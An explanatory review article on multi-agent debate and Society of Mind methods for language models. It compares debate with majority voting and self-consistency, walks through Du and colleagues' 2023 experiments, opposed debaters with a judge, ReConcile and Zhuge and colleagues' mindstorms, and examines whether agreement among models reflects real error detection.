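# Multi-agent debate and Society of Mind methods for improving language model answers, and how well they detect errors

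## How several language models can answer one question together

In multi-agent debate, several language models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and then revise their own. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and continues it. Du, Li and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), where they tried it on arithmetic, chess and factual questions. Related designs put one model in charge of several others, or have two models argue in front of a third that picks the winner. For *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), Motger, Oriol and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2025 and found 141 studies, 14 from 2023 and 70 from 2025.

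Researchers hope that models which read each other's work will catch mistakes that a single model would miss. Whether they do is harder to establish than it looks, because any improvement has to be compared with what a single model achieves when it is asked the same question several times and its most common answer is used, which takes much less computation.

### Why one model gives different answers

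A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a different pick early in a solution can lead to different reasoning and a different answer. The higher a setting called temperature, the more likely the software is to pick improbable tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one.

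Language models usually don't produce the same text every time at temperature 0, even though they should. Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the open model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The responses differed because servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the sums through rounding. Once the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

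So copies of one model can disagree without anyone giving them different instructions, and most debates rely on this. The standard term for each copy is "agent", meaning a running copy of a language model with its own prompt and its own record of the conversation. Elsewhere in AI, the word usually implies planning, memory and tool use, but many debate experiments need none of these, and their three "agents" are one model called three times. In each round, every agent reads the others' latest answers and writes a new one. Papers number these steps differently. The first, separate answers are "Round 1" in the illustrations of Du and colleagues and "round 0" in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a later study of how agents change their answers.

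A majority vote takes the most frequent answer among several agents or samples, even if that answer has less than half the votes. When all the votes come from independent samples of one model, the method is called self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning, sampled 40 solutions and counted only the final answers. One test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model far weaker than current ones, from 56.5% for a single answer at temperature 0 to 74.4%. Other gains were much smaller. The same model went from 79.0% to 80.7% on a test of common-sense questions, and the weaker UL2-20B went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

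Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the solution. This made almost no difference (74.1%, against 74.4% for the unweighted vote), because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. Voting can therefore improve answers even when these probabilities do little to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so voting on essays would first require a rule for deciding when two essays agree.

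Self-consistency, which takes a vote over independent samples, is the natural baseline for debate. Three agents that answer once and revise twice produce nine answers, so the fair comparison is with a vote over nine samples. Even that gives debate an advantage, because its agents use extra compute to process each other's text.

### The arithmetic of voting

The Marquis de Condorcet explained why counting votes helps in 1785, in his work on juries. Suppose three voters choose between two possible answers, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. If each is right 40% of the time, that probability is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the group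 does worse than any of its members.

| Each voter is right | Three independent voters | Five independent voters | Any number that always err together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 70% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 40% |

With more and more independent voters the first row climbs towards 100% and the second sinks towards zero.

The 40% row applies only when there are two possible answers. On an open question a model can be wrong in many ways, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model that is right only 30% of the time can still get the right answer by voting if its wrong answers are scattered. If the other 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong numbers, the right answer gets about 12 of 40 votes and each wrong one about 3. But if 45% of the samples give the same wrong answer, that answer wins. Drawing more samples only makes this outcome more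 certain, because a large vote finds the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right.

The table also assumes that all voters are equally accurate, but different models may not be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models separately on 305 multiple-choice questions, and scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. A plain majority vote would give the best and worst of these models equal weight. If one voter is right 90.5% of the time, two others are each right 57.7% of the time, and all three choose independently between two answers, their majority is right only 77.5% of the time, which is worse than the best voter alone.

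Independence is the most likely of these assumptions to fail. If three voters always make the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing, as the last column shows. Partial dependence removes only part of the gain. If three voters who are each right 70% of the time give identical answers on a random half of the questions and vote independently on the rest, the group is right 74.2% of the time, compared with 78.4% under full independence.

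Copies of one model have every reason to err together, since they share their training. Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong. With three wrong options to choose from, two models guessing at random would agree a third of the time. Real models agreed more often than that, and one pair of related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more, which is unsurprising. So did more accurate models, which is bad news for anyone who hopes that a panel of the best models will supply independent opinions. (Some researchers convert this kind of dependence into a number of effective independent voters, meaning the number of truly independent voters that would correct errors as well as the actual group does.)

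Debate deliberately reduces whatever independence the agents had at the start, because they read each other's answers. This helps only if the arguments improve the final answer beyond what a count of the first answers would give.

### Minsky's society and three ways to organise a group

Many of these systems get their name from *The Society of Mind* (1986), a book by Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT. Minsky set out to show that "you can build a mind from many little parts ..." (*Prologue*), and he called these parts agents. The theory grew partly out of a robot that he and Seymour Papert built around the end of the 1960s to copy structures made of toy blocks, a task for which no single method worked well by itself. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, compares an agent to a simple subroutine and warns against picturing a human community, because people are general-purpose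 and these agents are highly specialised. Some agents exist only to deal with mistakes: "censors" suppress lines of thought that have led to trouble before, and a "B-brain" watches the rest of the mind for signs that it is stuck in a loop. When two agents disagree, their manager can bring in a third that sees the problem differently instead of averaging their views. Du and colleagues cite the book as their inspiration, but a group of language models is close to the opposite of what Minsky described, because each member can already attempt the whole task alone and, in the simplest debates, none has the job of looking for errors.

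In the most common arrangement, the agents are peers. Each answers, reads what all the others wrote and revises, and after a fixed number of rounds a majority vote decides the final answer. Motger and colleagues identified 151 distinct designs in the 141 studies. In 72.2% of the designs, every agent could read what every other agent wrote, and 81.5% used the same underlying model for all agents. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 78.1% of the designs, so the field's knowledge of debate is largely about GPT. Some peer debates have no fixed length and stop as soon as everyone agrees. *Free-MAD* (2025) argues that such a debate also stops when everyone agrees on a wrong answer, which leaves no later round to correct it.

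A second arrangement is a hierarchy. A lead agent, or orchestrator, splits the task into parts, assigns them to sub-agents, monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change course or stop. *InconLens* (2026) counts this among the designs most widely used in practice. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) compared it with peer debate in one experiment. The debate had three solvers that saw all earlier answers, used three model calls per round and ended in a vote. The hierarchy used four calls per round. Its maths, science and code agents worked in parallel, and an orchestrator sent them feedback after each round and wrote the final answer after the last. The sub-agents did not see each other's work, so if the orchestrator overlooked a mistake by one of them, no other agent could notice it. A hybrid version did let the sub-agents see each other's work. Motger and colleagues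 do not count a system as debate if its agents merely pass along the results of separate subtasks, so findings about debates do not necessarily apply to teams of this kind.

In the remaining arrangement, two or more debaters argue before a judge, usually another language model, which reads the exchange and decides. A judge appeared in 38.4% of the designs that Motger and colleagues examined. Designers tend to use one when counting answers can't settle the question, as in grading an essay or weighing a diagnosis. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), a study of agents that turn written planning problems into mathematical ones, notes that a judge that only selects between two wrong solutions will choose a wrong one, while peers that keep working may arrive at a solution that neither had at the start.

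### Right answers, agreement and the detection of errors

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the group's final answer is right. Measuring it requires a reference answer for every question and a rule for turning the agents' answers into one.

Consensus is agreement among the agents on one answer, right or wrong. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures it separately from accuracy. For the questions on which the agents initially disagreed, the study reports how many ended in unanimity and how many of those unanimous answers were correct. A hypothetical example shows why both figures are needed. Suppose three agents answer 100 questions and disagree on 40. After the debate, they are unanimous on 30 of the 40, and 18 of those 30 answers are correct. The debate has turned 75% of the disagreements into consensus, but 40% of those consensus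 answers are wrong. Overall accuracy may not reveal this, because it can still be close to 80% if the other 60 questions were easy.

Agents that agree on an answer may not agree on the reasons for it. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) criticizes medical question-answering systems for treating a shared answer as a sign of sound clinical reasoning. It reports finding no earlier method that checked whether agents with the same answer had reasoned in compatible ways.

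Error detection means identifying an answer or step as wrong, and researchers can score it only against labels that mark where the errors are. They use two measures: recall is the share of errors that the group of models found, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. If 20 of 100 solutions contain an error and the group flags 15 solutions, 12 of them correctly, its recall is 60% and its precision is 80%. Both measures are necessary because overall accuracy can hide missed errors. A group that flagged nothing would be right about 80 of the 100 solutions but would find none of the errors.

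A gain in accuracy does not show that models have detected errors. If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, even though no voter has examined another's work. Measuring how individual agents change their answers gives better evidence of error detection. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports the recovery rate, which is how often an agent that was wrong in one round is right in the next. It also reports the oracle gap, the difference between how often at least one agent has the right answer and how often the group selects it. But an agent can recover by copying a neighbour who happened to be right, without finding out what was wrong with its own solution.

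Papers report accuracy far more often than the quality of the consensus or the share of errors found. Motger and colleagues counted designs rather than metrics, but their counts are consistent with this pattern. Most of the studies use general-knowledge, maths or logic questions, where a benchmark supplies the right answer and a gain is easy to show. Only 6.0% of the 151 designs included a verifier, an agent that checks whether the others' statements are correct.

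## The 2023 experiment that introduced multi-agent debate

In the first debate experiment, Du and colleagues at MIT and Google had every agent both solve the problem and judge the other agents' solutions, with no separate verifier. They posted their paper in May 2023 and published a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024, with extra experiments and a few changed numbers.

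### The procedure

The method needs only the ability to send text to a model and read its reply. Each agent first answers separately. A program then sends each agent a new prompt containing the other agents' complete answers, including their reasoning, and asks for an updated answer. Each later round repeats this step with the latest answers. The separate first answers count as round 1, so a "two-round" debate includes only one round of revision.

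The wording of the new prompt matters. The "short" prompt asks for a new answer "Based off the opinion of other agents", while the "long" prompt tells the model to use those opinions "as additional advice". The names refer to the length of the debates, as the prompts themselves are about equally long. Agents agreed sooner with the short prompt. In 2023, Du and colleagues measured 96.1% consensus with the short prompt and 92.3% with the long one after three rounds on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems. But the long prompt led to more correct answers. In general, they found that prompts that made agents more "stubborn" about their own solutions produced longer debates and better final answers.

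The researchers did not test why. A likely reason is that an agent that immediately adopts another agent's answer removes its own solution from the debate. If the adopted answer is wrong, the next round's prompts may no longer contain anything that contradicts it. If the agent keeps its own answer for another round, both solutions stay in the prompts and the other agents can compare them again.

Du and colleagues suspected that models come to agree easily in debates because companies train them to follow instructions and to write replies that people rate highly. In the ICML version of their paper, they compared a small open model, Llama 7B, with the same model after such training. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, consensus after the debate was 74.3% without the training and 100% with it.

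### The treasure chest

The paper's main illustration is a three-round debate between two agents about how many gems are in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in total. Agent 2 answers 595 from the start. Agent 1 calls the number of rubies *x* and writes the number of emeralds as 2(*x* − 35), subtracting the 35 in the wrong place. Instead of calculating *x*, it then tries out some values, settles on 40 and answers 225.

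In round 2, Agent 1 adopts the figure of 140 rubies. It also describes its own mistake quite well, though in the third person, writing that the agent that found 225 had subtracted 35 when counting the emeralds, "rather than twice the number of rubies". Then it makes the same kind of mistake again, gets 245 emeralds and answers 560. In round 3, it writes that it agrees with the agent that found 595 and gives that answer without mentioning emeralds.

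Agent 1 identified its mistake in one round but still gave a wrong answer. It reached the right answer in another round, when it only adopted another agent's answer. Most of the published results come from two-round debates, and after two rounds the agents in this one were still split between 560 and 595.

Other transcripts in the paper are just as mixed. One question is how many opponents John lost to if he arm-wrestled 20 people and beat 80% of them. The agent that first answered 25 changed to the correct answer, 4, but wrote that the "error" was in the solution that had given 4 from the start. In a problem about house plants, the agent with the wrong answer redid the calculation correctly without saying what had been wrong the first time. In one about hotel laundry, the agent with the right answer noted that the other had multiplied the 80 rooms by 9 items instead of 15, and the other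 agent recounted and changed its answer. The laundry case looks most like error detection, but Du and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common each kind is.

### Results against one answer and against a vote

In the main experiments, three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a 2023 ChatGPT model far weaker than current ones, debated as agents for two rounds. The arithmetic questions were expressions such as 12+15\*21+0-3\*27. The biographies were of 524 computer scientists. For most of the other tasks, Du and colleagues used 100 questions each.

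| Accuracy in % | One answer | One answer, then a self-check | Vote (2023 version) | Vote (ICML version) | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 69.0 ± 4.6 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| MMLU | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | none | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | none | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 45.2 ± 2.9 |
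| Biographies | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | none | none | 73.8 ± 2.3 |

Debate has the best result in every row. Its main results are the same in both versions of the paper, but the accuracy of voting on arithmetic rose from 69.0% to 75.0%, which cut debate's lead from 12.8 points to 6.8. Du and colleagues do not explain the change, and another table in the ICML version gives voting's accuracy as 74.0%.

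In the 2023 version, Du and colleagues did not test majority voting on the factual tasks, on the grounds that individual responses were hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but not of MMLU's multiple-choice answers. When they added majority voting for the ICML version, it scored 67.0% on 100 MMLU questions, 4.1 points below debate.

These samples are too small to settle such small differences. The error margins on GSM8K and MMLU are about one standard error for 100 questions, and a 95% confidence interval would be roughly twice as wide. On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by four questions. Some scores, such as 81.8%, are impossible for 100 questions marked once each, so it is unclear how many answers they rest on. The ICML version adds two more sets of GSM8K problems, on which debate scored 81% and 84%, and the vote scored 76% both times. Over all three sets, debate got 250 of 300 problems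 right and the vote got 233. This is better evidence than the original table, but the lead is still only 17 problems.

The vote baseline was reasonably fair because it used six answers, the same number that three agents write in two rounds. On arithmetic, the vote generated 564 tokens per question and debate generated 548, not counting the text that agents have to read. In a larger comparison, ten agents wrote 20 answers over two rounds of debate and beat a vote over 50 answers by 96.0% to 92.0% on arithmetic, 89.0% to 85.0% on GSM8K and 71.0% to 67.0% on MMLU. Debate also beat voting with two other models, by 56% to 45% with GPT-4 on MATH, a set of harder maths problems, and by 29.3% to 25.7% with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on GSM8K. No single result is conclusive, but all of them favour debate.

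The comparison was less fair on a second chess task, in which the model suggested the best next move and a chess program, Stockfish, scored it. Debate scored 122.9 and the vote 105.2 (102.2 in the 2023 version). But the vote could count only the first answers, which were bare moves about eight tokens long, whereas the debate prompt asked for "updated thoughts" on the best move. As a result, debate generated about 200 tokens per question and the vote only 49. Writing out reasons can improve a model's answer even without debate, so both the written reasons and the debate may have contributed to the gain.

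Du and colleagues also ran debates in which agents saw only each other's final answers, without the reasoning. Accuracy dropped from 81.8% to 77.5% on arithmetic, from 85.0% to 81.6% on GSM8K and from 71.1% to 63.0% on MMLU. The first two scores are barely above those from voting, and the third is below. Most of debate's advantage over voting therefore seems to depend on agents reading each other's reasoning rather than merely copying answers.

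Debate also kept its advantage when the prompt included eight worked examples, scoring 89% on GSM8K against 84% for the vote. But Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, tested a wider range of models and tasks and found that a single agent with a strong prompt did almost as well as the best discussion method. Discussion was ahead only when the prompt contained no worked examples.

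### How the biographies were scored

The biographies had no vote baseline in either version, and their scores are the hardest to interpret. ChatGPT graded each biography against a list of reference facts taken from Wikipedia, answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to whether the biography was consistent with each fact. In the 2023 version, Du and colleagues write that they ignored the facts marked "uncertain".

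This rule can reward a biography for leaving facts out. An agent that gives a wrong date risks a "no", while one that gives no date may get an "uncertain", which isn't penalized. Du and colleagues observed that debating agents tended to drop facts they disagreed on, so part of the rise from 66.0% to 73.8% could come from saying less. That may still be an improvement, since a short, accurate biography is better than a long one with false claims, but it wouldn't show that the agents knew more facts.

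The grading also misses any false statement that doesn't conflict with a fact on the list, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples is a debate about Stephen Bourne, who wrote the Bourne shell, a program for typing commands to a Unix computer. In the first round, one of the two agents wrote that he had also created its successor, bash. Brian Fox wrote bash, but after the debate both biographies credited Bourne with it.

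For the ICML version, Du and colleagues had people check 100 of ChatGPT's verdicts, and 93 were right. In six of the other seven, ChatGPT was too strict, judging a biography inconsistent with a fact when the biography only left out part of that fact. ChatGPT was therefore mostly competent as a grader, and the weakness is in the scoring rule.

### More agents, more rounds and different agents

Du and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic rose with each agent they added to a two-round debate. In a three-agent debate, it rose with each round up to the fourth and then levelled off. With five or more agents, the combined answers became too long for the model, so ChatGPT summarised them first. Summaries also helped groups of three, raising accuracy from 85% to 87% on GSM8K and from 71.1% to 73.0% on MMLU.

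Two experiments made the agents less alike. When the prompts told the agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, MMLU accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. In the other experiment, ChatGPT debated with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on 20 GSM8K problems. Alone, Bard solved 11 and ChatGPT solved 14. Together they solved 17, or 85%. This was a weak early sign that mixed teams might do better, since three copies of ChatGPT also scored 85% on the main set of 100 problems.

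### When every agent starts out wrong

Du and colleagues emphasise that in many cases all the agents began with wrong answers and still ended with the right one, so debate does more than amplify a right answer that one agent already has. For example, three agents calculated 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26 and got 236, −214 and 210. After one revision, all three gave the correct answer, 160. A vote over the first answers could not have produced 160, because no agent had proposed it.

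This is an advantage over voting, but it doesn't prove that the agents found each other's mistakes. Two such cases include the full reasoning, and the mistakes in both were simple arithmetic slips. In the first, the agents answered 441 and 447 when the right answer was 403. Both had correctly reached 395 + 8 but added it wrong. In the second, one agent slipped in the final addition and the other added the number 22 twice. Both recalculated and got the right answer, 400. One of them criticised the other's work, but it objected to a harmless subtraction and missed the repeated 22. Either agent might have fixed its slip just by redoing the calculation.

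A reflection control, in which agents revise their answers without seeing each other's, can test this explanation. The ICML version includes a similar control, a group of agents that each checked their own work. The group scored 76.0% on arithmetic, 80.0% on GSM8K and 65.0% on MMLU, about the same as the vote and 4 to 6 points below debate. Self-checking was therefore not enough to match debate, although the control's margins of error are also over 4 points.

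The debate between ChatGPT and Bard contains a better example of one agent learning from another. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When she is 40% of the way through, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The right answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. ChatGPT answered 120 because it counted only the remaining 120 GB after the restart. Bard answered 100, but correctly stated in its solution that the whole file takes 100 minutes to download. ChatGPT used this figure in its revised solution and reached 160.

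### When the agents agree on a wrong answer

Agents also switched from correct answers to wrong ones during debates. In one problem, Courtney says that 48 people were at a concert, which overstates the attendance by 20%. One agent correctly answered 40, because 1.2 × 40 = 48. The other took 20% off 48 and got 38. In the second round, the first agent wrote that the other's answer was incorrect, but then used the same faulty method and answered 38. Both agents repeated 38 in the third round.

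In a problem about a toy factory, neither agent started with the right answer, 18. One of them found it in round 2. In round 3, that agent set up the same equation but solved it wrongly, and both agents answered 3.6.

In a third debate, the agents had no disagreement to resolve because they made the same mistake. Both left out the same 60 dishes when adding up two people's socks and dishes, and answered 120 instead of 180. In the next two rounds, each agent wrote that it agreed with the other.

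Agents can also adopt a false reason along with an answer. In a chess debate, one agent recommended moving the queen because this would attack a bishop on f5. The other agent disagreed for one round, then accepted both the move and the reason. But the bishop had left f5 several moves earlier, and White had since captured it.

Du and colleagues listed this among the limitations of their method in 2023. Debates usually converged on one answer, but not always the right one. When the answer was wrong, the models would still "confidently affirm" it and point out that it matched everyone else's. Du and colleagues thought this was partly because the models judged their own uncertainty poorly. When asked directly, agents reported high confidence in every answer. How easily an agent changed its mind was more informative. Other agents could hardly ever persuade it to change its answer about a fact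 if many copies of the model had given the same answer. Du and colleagues suggested using this "ease of persuasion" as a measure of confidence. It would not have helped with the socks and dishes, where both agents made the same mistake and neither had a reason to change its answer.

The ICML version doesn't list this limitation, but its appendix has data that can be used to estimate how common the problem was. Du and colleagues report that consensus after debate was 89.3% on arithmetic, 88.6% on GSM8K, 89.2% on MMLU and 96.0% on legal chess moves. If these are the shares of questions on which all agents agreed, subtracting the accuracy on each task gives the minimum share on which they all agreed on the same wrong answer. That minimum is only 3.6% on GSM8K, but 18.1% on MMLU and 50.8% on the chess task, where consensus was highest and accuracy lowest. The agents therefore agreed on an illegal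 move for at least half of the chess questions.

### Opposed debaters with a judge

Two other groups published versions of debate in the same year. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) tried to solve a problem they called "degeneration of thought", in which a model that has settled on an answer rarely produces new ideas when asked to reflect. They had an "affirmative" debater answer first and instructed a "negative" debater to dispute that answer and give its own. After each round, a judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution. If not, the debate continues for up to three rounds, after which the judge must extract an answer from what the debaters have written.

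Liang and colleagues tested multi-agent debate on 200 arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, Alice walks up a hill at 1 m/s and back down at 3 m/s, and the debaters had to find her average speed. The affirmative debater answered 2 m/s, which is wrong. The negative debater objected, also wrongly, that the answer depended on the distance. When the affirmative debater replied that the distance was the same both ways, the negative debater used this to calculate the right answer, 1.5 m/s. Over all the puzzles, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% with a single answer, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% without debate. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several samples, may have been weak here because Liang and colleagues give temperature 0 as their general setting, and samples drawn at temperature 0 would hardly differ.

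Moderate disagreement worked best. In translation, the study's other task, results got worse when the prompt required the debaters to disagree on every point, and also when there were three or four debaters instead of two. In debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, a GPT-4 judge chose GPT-4's answer more often, by 136 to 52 when GPT-4 argued the negative side and by 120 to 77 when it argued the affirmative. Liang and colleagues took this as favouritism towards the judge's own model, but GPT-4 was also the better model, so an impartial judge would probably have chosen its answers more often too.

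Du and colleagues later ran this design on their own tasks, where it scored 51.5% on arithmetic, 61.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% on MMLU. All three scores are lower than those of a single ChatGPT answer. Assigned opposition may suit puzzles on which the first answer is usually wrong, as it was for about three quarters of Liang and colleagues' questions. When the first answer is usually right, an agent with orders to dispute it will mostly be arguing for something false. (It is also possible that the design did worse because its rivals were running it.)

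### A round table of different models

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) kept the cooperative style of debate but used three different models: ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each agent gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. During the discussion, each agent receives the explanations and confidences, with the answers grouped to show how many agents support each one. On most tasks it also receives a few human-written explanations that had previously led the other models to correct a wrong answer. The discussion ends when all the agents agree, or after three rounds.

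The final vote gives more weight to confident agents. Because models tend to report high confidence whatever they answer, Chen and colleagues widened the gaps between scores when converting them to votes. A confidence of 1.0 counts as 1 vote, 0.9 as 0.8, 0.8 as 0.5 and 0.7 as 0.3. One agent with a confidence of 1.0 can therefore outvote two that agree on a different answer at 0.7.

On 100 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which need some common-sense reasoning, the round table scored 79.0%. When Chen and colleagues replaced the three models with three copies of ChatGPT, accuracy fell to 72.2%. Removing the confidence ratings lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error, so the mixture of models mattered much more than the confidence weighting. The discussion also helped, since a weighted vote over the agents' answers before the discussion scored 74.3%.

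Their baselines also included an early outside test of the original debate method, in which three copies of ChatGPT debated for three rounds. Another baseline, self-consistency, also used ChatGPT and made the same average number of model calls as the round table, which often stopped early.

| Accuracy in % | Self-consistency | Debate between three ChatGPT copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StrategyQA | 73.3 | 66.7 |
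| CommonsenseQA | 73.0 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Date understanding | 69.3 | 68.0 |

Debate clearly outperformed self-consistency, a voting method, only on algebra. On the two common-sense tests, self-consistency scored 6.6 and 10.3 points higher. Larger experiments compared debate with voting two years later.

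## Societies of mind built from many models and found inside one

In the debates described so far, every agent can attempt the whole question. Zhuge, Liu and colleagues took Minsky's idea more literally in *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023). They built groups whose members could often do only part of a task, such as describing a picture or writing questions about it. In January 2026, Kim, Lai and colleagues argued in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that a society can also form inside a single model, whose written reasoning may read like a discussion among several people. If they are right, some of the benefits of debate may be possible with only one model.

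### How a mindstorm runs

A "mindstorm" is an exchange in which models interview each other in ordinary language, usually over several rounds. The idea comes partly from Minsky and partly from a 2015 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the paper. In that proposal, one neural network learns to question another by sending it lists of numbers. Models in a mindstorm use ordinary language instead, so researchers can add or replace a model without redesigning the others, and they can read the whole exchange.

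The main test used multiple-choice questions about pictures. Two copies of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that accepted only text, served as "organizer" and "leader". Three smaller models, BLIP2, OFA and mPLUG, could process images but were weak at language. The vision models first described the picture. The organizer then wrote a sub-question, the vision models answered it, and the organizer used their answers to write the next one, for up to ten rounds. The organizer then summarised the exchange in a few sentences. The leader chose one of the four options, using the original question and this summary.

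One picture showed a plane at an airport, and the question was in which century "these" were invented. The organizer asked about the style of the plane, then about the year of the first powered, controlled flight. One vision model answered "1903" and another answered "By the first mate". The organizer's summary included only the first of these answers, and the leader chose the twentieth century.

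### What the interviews added

Zhuge and colleagues tested the group on about 1,100 questions from A-OKVQA, which take both the picture and some outside knowledge to answer. All the models are far weaker than current ones.

| System | Accuracy in % |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 26.7 |
| text-davinci-003 without the picture | 43.8 |
| BLIP2 alone | 44.8 |
| text-davinci-003 with an image caption | 54.5 |
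| GPV-2, a vision model trained on this task | 60.3 |
| Group with all three vision models, one round | 55.8 |
| Group with BLIP2 only, ten rounds | 59.5 |
| Group with OFA only, ten rounds | 62.1 |
| Group with BLIP2 and OFA, ten rounds | 65.1 |
| Group with all three vision models, ten rounds | 67.4 |

The full group easily beat each of its members, but most of the gain came from asking more questions. With one round of questions, three vision models scored 55.8%, barely more than the text model with a caption. With ten rounds, a single vision model was enough to reach 59.5% or 62.1%.

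BLIP2 alone did hardly better than a text model that wasn't given the picture. Zhuge and colleagues suspected that vision models often gave answers that matched none of the four options. Part of the group's advantage may therefore come from including a model that can answer in the test's format.

The experiment also didn't compare the setups with an equal number of answers. In ten rounds, three vision models answer 30 sub-questions, while one model answers ten. Without a test in which OFA alone answers 30, we can't tell how much of the rise from 62.1% to 67.4% came from having different models and how much from having more answers.

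### Monarchies and democracies

Zhuge and colleagues call the arrangement above a "monarchy", because the vision models only answer questions and have no say in the decision. To turn it into a "democracy", they gave the vision models three rights, one after another, in mindstorms of five rounds:

- With the right to know, each model saw the others' answers from the previous round. Accuracy fell from 66.2% to 64.2%.
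- With the right to change, each model could also replace its answers to the sub-questions with another model's at the end. Accuracy fell to 63.2%.
- With the right to execute, the vision models voted on the final answer instead of leaving it to the leader. Accuracy was 63.4%.

The loss was small, with the full democracy getting about 31 fewer of the 1,100 questions right than the monarchy. The right to know, which is the closest of the three to debate, accounted for about 22 of those. Zhuge and colleagues attributed the loss to the vision models' poor grasp of language and expected that stronger models might reverse the result.

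Democracy did better at another task, finding the moment in a first-person video that answers a question. Four copies of ChatGPT each read a written narration of a different part of the video and told the others what they had found. Then either an editor combined their suggestions or the four voted. The first suggestion was right for 8.9% of 192 queries with the vote and 6.8% with the editor, a difference of only four queries. A system trained for the task reached 20.0%. Zhuge and colleagues suggested that the editor's extra summary could lose information. A second round of discussion did not help either arrangement.

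In one of these searches, the group had to find when someone took an object out of a car. Only one agent's part of the narration mentioned this, and the other three trusted its report after some discussion. They were right to, but all four agents agreed based on a single observation.

### The society of 129

The largest group wrote prompts for DALL-E 2, an image generator. It had 26 "artists", each working in a different style, such as Cubism. Each artist consisted of three copies of ChatGPT: one asked questions about the picture, one answered them, and one turned the exchange into a detailed prompt. Fifty "critics" with occupations such as lawyer, nurse and truck driver then voted on the 26 prompts, and a "collector" counted the votes. (The paper gives a total of 129 members, but these parts and DALL-E 2 add up to 130.)

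Every member except DALL-E 2 was a copy of ChatGPT with an assigned role, so the 50 votes may have carried far less information than 50 independent votes. Zhuge and colleagues judged the results only by looking at them, and found the group's images generally more artistic than those from the original prompts. The experiment therefore showed that a group this large can run, but did not show that it needed to be so large.

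Another group revised prompts for a generator of 3D models. With the revised prompts, the average score on four test prompts was 29.1, compared with 30.3 for the generator alone. Zhuge and colleagues describe the score as a measure of similarity to the prompt, which suggests that higher is better, but they count lower scores as better. It's therefore unclear whether the revisions helped.

### Errors that survived the mindstorm

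Zhuge and colleagues don't report how often the members agreed on a wrong answer or how many errors they caught on the scored tasks. Their evidence of error correction is the plane example, in which the organizer left out "By the first mate" though it had been prompted only to summarise the exchange. It may have identified the nonsense by comparing the answers, but it could have done so without comparing them if it had learned the date of the first flight in training.

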